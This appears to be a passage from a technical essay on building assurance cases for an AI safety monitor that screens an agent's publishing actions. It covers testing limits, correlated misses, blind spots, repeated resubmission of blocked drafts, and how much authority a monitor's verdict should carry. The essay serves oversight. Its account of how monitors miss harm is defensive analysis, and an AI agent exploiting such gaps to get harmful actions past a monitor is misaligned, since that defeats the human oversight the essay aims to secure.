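Prior knowledge can greatly reduce or increase the amount of failure-free testing needed to show that a system is safe. In an example from Zhao, Salako and colleagues, a company wants to show that its self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The ordinary method, which doesn't use prior knowledge, requires 275 million miles without a death. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, the requirement falls to 69 million miles. With 10% prior confidence, it rises to 476 million. In both cases, no amount of driving without a death could show that the cars are more than a hundred times safer, because the prior belief gives no support for a stricter claim.

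A figure like 90% is hard to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, attribute such confidence in aircraft software to a near-complete understanding of how it works. They suspect that the method may not apply to machine-learning components because nobody understands them that well.

A good track record is a weak substitute. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that after n successes in n projects, someone who began with no opinion should put the next project's probability of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose first two monitors succeeded would therefore give its third a 75% chance, and only if the third is the same kind of product. For a language model that forecasts web pages, the company should probably use the upper rows of the table. It could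 justify using the bottom row for a small program with a proof that it removes unapproved columns, but only for that function.

Confidence in an old version also carries over to a new one less well than one might expect. In the driving example, suppose a car is updated after 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the original car needed, because the original assessment could draw on strong confidence in the design.

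Failures complicate the inference further. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies it to a car's safety monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The assessor in the paper believes that the monitor is probably good and that its total error rate cannot be zero. These beliefs are consistent with a good monitor whose errors are all false alarms. A single recorded miss rules out that monitor. Because the assessor's confidence might have rested entirely on that possibility, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it.

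If the assessor can also justify a small minimum rate for each type of error, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one example, recovery takes about 10¹³ further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times the number given by a calculation that counts misses and false alarms together as "failures". Leaving out the type of error gives the more optimistic answer here, so the office log should record which type each error was.

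### How far testing can go

Testing soon becomes impractical as the target gets stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Observing its first failure would take 1.14 million years of testing on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

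Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Someone who starts with no knowledge of a system and watches it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, a monitor that has caught 300 harmful drafts without a miss has an even chance of catching all of the next 300. Its chance of catching all of the year's 950 harmful text reports is 300/(300 + 950), or 24%.

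Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in real use. An office monitor may be one, since it checks a few hundred drafts a day and could check thousands an hour. But showing that it misses at most one harmful draft in a million would require about three million tests without a miss. A company might be able to pay for the computing, but it could not write three million realistic, independent harmful drafts or establish the right verdict for each.

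Multiplying two monitors' miss rates to get a low limit assumes that their misses are independent. If each misses 1% of harmful drafts, multiplication gives a combined miss rate of one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli reject the independence assumption for software. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder for everyone. In the office, a report that identifies someone by job title is likely to get past both monitors. Demonstrating the one-in-10,000 rate directly would take about 30,000 clean tests.

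Littlewood and Strigini also found that a good development record followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. This matters less for an office that can accept a limit of one in a thousand than for one whose mistakes could kill people.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The total of 19.5 is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that every calculated risk has this condition attached. If X is the harm and A means that the argument is sound, then

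P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a risk is estimated at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind the estimate has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.99 in a million and the case where it is flawed contributes 10 in a million, so the total risk is about 11 in a million. Lowering the estimate to one in a billion would still leave the total at about 10 in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

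A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and hospital studies that imply errors in 1% to 2% of drug doses. They recommend looking for flaws separately in an argument's theory, model and calculations. In the office argument, the theory is that past tests predict later verdicts, the model divides harmful actions into 950 inside the domain and 50 outside, and the calculation is the sum.

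Suppose the company puts the chance of a serious flaw at 5%, and thinks that half of the 1,000 harmful actions would then get through. The limit becomes 0.95 × 19.5 + 0.05 × 500, or 43.5. Ord and colleagues consider the correction useful mainly for very small risks, since a tiny allowance for error hardly changes a risk of 10%. Here the allowance is large enough to more than double the stated risk, even though that risk is not tiny. Both new inputs are guesses, so the company should try other values, but leaving them out would amount to guessing that the chance of a flaw is zero.

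In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) suggests two ways to reduce this part of the risk. One is a backup claim, which still limits the harm if the main claim is false. For example, a script that searches the finished page for staff numbers might stop half the leaks even if everything the company believes about the world model is wrong. The limit would then fall from 43.5 to 31.

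Operation without surprises also provides evidence. If half of all harmful actions were getting through, about 40 would get through in the first month, and staff would probably hear of at least one. A month without such reports is therefore good evidence against a flaw that large, unless the harmful actions getting through are of a kind that nobody notices.

### Recording the argument and its doubts

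An argument with this many parts should be written down so that other people can find its mistakes. Engineers do this with an assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. The company's main claim could be that the monitor will miss an average of no more than 19.5 harmful actions in the next 100,000. Supporting claims would cover the number of harmful actions, the miss rate, the detector and the person.

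In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that each step of the argument be deductive, so that anyone who accepts the supporting claims must also accept the main one. This helps find missing assumptions. Suppose the company doesn't mention repeated proposals. A critic can accept every supporting claim and still reject the total, because three attempts at each harmful action would raise it to 38. The company then has to state and show that the agent cannot resubmit a blocked draft.

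Logic cannot settle whether 300 drafts were independent. A note on SRI's assurance cases page therefore recommends judging the evidence at the bottom of a case differently from the reasoning above it. The office case should list reasons to doubt its claims, which engineers call defeaters, such as "the testers copied their own reports". Each should have an answer or a statement that nobody has one.

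In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) centre the assurance case on the world model. They argue that ordinary software can check whether a car's plan is safe if it has an accurate model of the car's surroundings, so most of the remaining doubt concerns the model. The model must be "safely approximate", meaning that every action that is safe in the model must also be safe in the world. This is the same idea as soundness in guaranteed safe AI.

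Jha and colleagues propose a system that continually predicts what its sensors will detect. One branch of the assurance case has to show that when prediction errors are small, the model is accurate enough to be safe. Another has to show that the system responds safely when they are large. They identify blind spots as the main danger to the first branch, giving the example of a car that cannot see red cars. Its sensors detect none and its model contains none, so its predictions are accurate until it hits one. They propose finding such blind spots before deployment by testing the system in simulated worlds whose contents the testers know. The equivalent for office work is a set of drafts in which testers have planted hidden columns and comments.

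The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It treats the safety check as the easier part, which is reasonable for collisions but less so for privacy, where the rules can fail even when the forecast is perfect.

### Whether measured error rates are enough

A critic could say that the company should ignore the world model and look only at the monitor's error rates. The company's concern is missed harm, and the 300 tests measure it directly, covering mistakes about the draft, the publishing tool and the privacy rules together. A wrong forecast does no damage if the verdict is right, and in the sandbox experiments described earlier, replacing forecasts with real outcomes made only one of three agents safer.

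The critic would be right if the testers could draw their 300 drafts at random from the harmful ones that the agent will propose. About 15 would then come from outside the domain, and a monitor that missed all of these would almost certainly fail the test. If it caught all 300, the 1% limit would apply to the whole mixture, and the company would not need a separate allowance for unfamiliar cases or any theory of how the monitor works.

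But the company does not have that sample. Its testers wrote the harmful drafts, and the agent's future proposals do not exist yet. Even a large real sample can go out of date. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car completes a million miles safely, but human drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

If all 300 test drafts were text reports and the company applied the 1% limit to all 1,000 harmful actions, it would expect at most 10 misses, but the correct limit without a detector is 59.5. To notice the mistake, someone has to know that the publishing tool may treat spreadsheets differently, which is part of the world that the monitor is supposed to model.

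Forecasts also let the company learn from the year's 99,000 harmless drafts. It can find wrong forecasts among them, even though a miss is possible only in the other 1,000 actions.

The case for relying on error rates alone is strongest when a monitor outputs only "allow" or "block", because the company has little other evidence. The company should then use the monitor only in a narrow domain. For other monitors, error rates should still come first, because good forecasts don't make up for a high miss rate. Evidence about the world model helps the company decide which actions those rates apply to.

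### Matching authority to the limit

A verdict can serve as advice to a person, or it can block or permit an action. As with model risk in V&V 40, the evidence required depends on how much influence the verdict has and on what happens if it is wrong.

| Authority | Result of a mistake | Required before use |
|---|---|---|
| Advise: a person sees the verdict and decides | The verdict misleads the person | A limit on the harm that the person and the monitor miss together |
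| Block: "unsafe" stops the action | A harmless action waits | A limit on false alarms, and a person who can lift the block |
| Permit: "safe" releases the action | Harm gets out | A limit on missed harm, with allowances for outside cases and a flawed argument, that is below what the company will tolerate |

Blocking requires the least evidence about missed harm, because a monitor that catches only half of all harmful actions still prevents that half. But a monitor that blocks "unsafe" actions and lets everything else through is also permitting actions. Its authority is limited to blocking only if someone or something else decides whether the remaining actions go ahead. Blocking can also do harm, for example by delaying an urgent security notice, so the person who can lift a block has to be available.

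Suppose the company will tolerate 50 harmful releases per 100,000 actions on its internal site, where it can withdraw a page, and 5 on the public site. With a limit of 43.5, the company can let a "safe" verdict authorize internal publication but can use it only as advice for the public site. Testing more drafts would not change this, because the allowance for a flawed argument is 25, which already exceeds the public site's 5. To let the verdict authorize public publication, the company would first need a strong backup check or good evidence that the argument has no such flaw.

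Permission should apply only inside the declared domain, which should include a limit on how many steps the monitor forecasts. A person should decide cases outside that domain.

The company can also set a quota on the actions it permits. At 43.5 misses per 100,000 actions, it should expect up to one miss in about 2,300 actions. It could allow about 2,300 actions, investigate any leaks and wrong forecasts, and then decide whether to allow more. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar staged approach, in which a system with strong prior assurance and n clean hours of testing is likely to run for another 10n hours without failure. A monitor that depends on a language model has no comparable prior assurance, so its quota should grow more slowly.

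The permission should end after any change that reopens the assessment, or after too many wrong forecasts. The monitor can still block, but a person has to approve whatever it passes until testers have repeated the relevant trials.
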